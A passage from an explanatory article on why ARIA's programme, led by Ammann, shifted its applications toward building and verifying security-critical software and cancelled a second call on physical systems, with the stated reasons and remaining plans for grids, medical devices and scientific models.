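ARIA then made cybersecurity the main focus of the programme's applications and cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end, according to Ammann's programme page, which gives the total budget as £59 million. A new call, open until July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

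Besides the pace of AI progress, ARIA's sources give several reasons for these changes:

- The programme could no longer assume that high-risk AI would be kept from open release.
- Better AI attackers had made secure software more urgent.
- With less time to make a difference, Dalrymple preferred a field in which results come back quickly.
- International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

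These reasons do not include any failure of models of physical systems, and ARIA says that its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged. Ammann notes that in an earlier American programme, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But with the second call cancelled, the programme will produce less evidence about physical systems, the area Dickson doubts most.

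Ammann's plan still includes power grids, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools mature, along with scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy, whose causal structure is uncertain. For these scientific models, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Smith asked for much the same change of wording in 1985.
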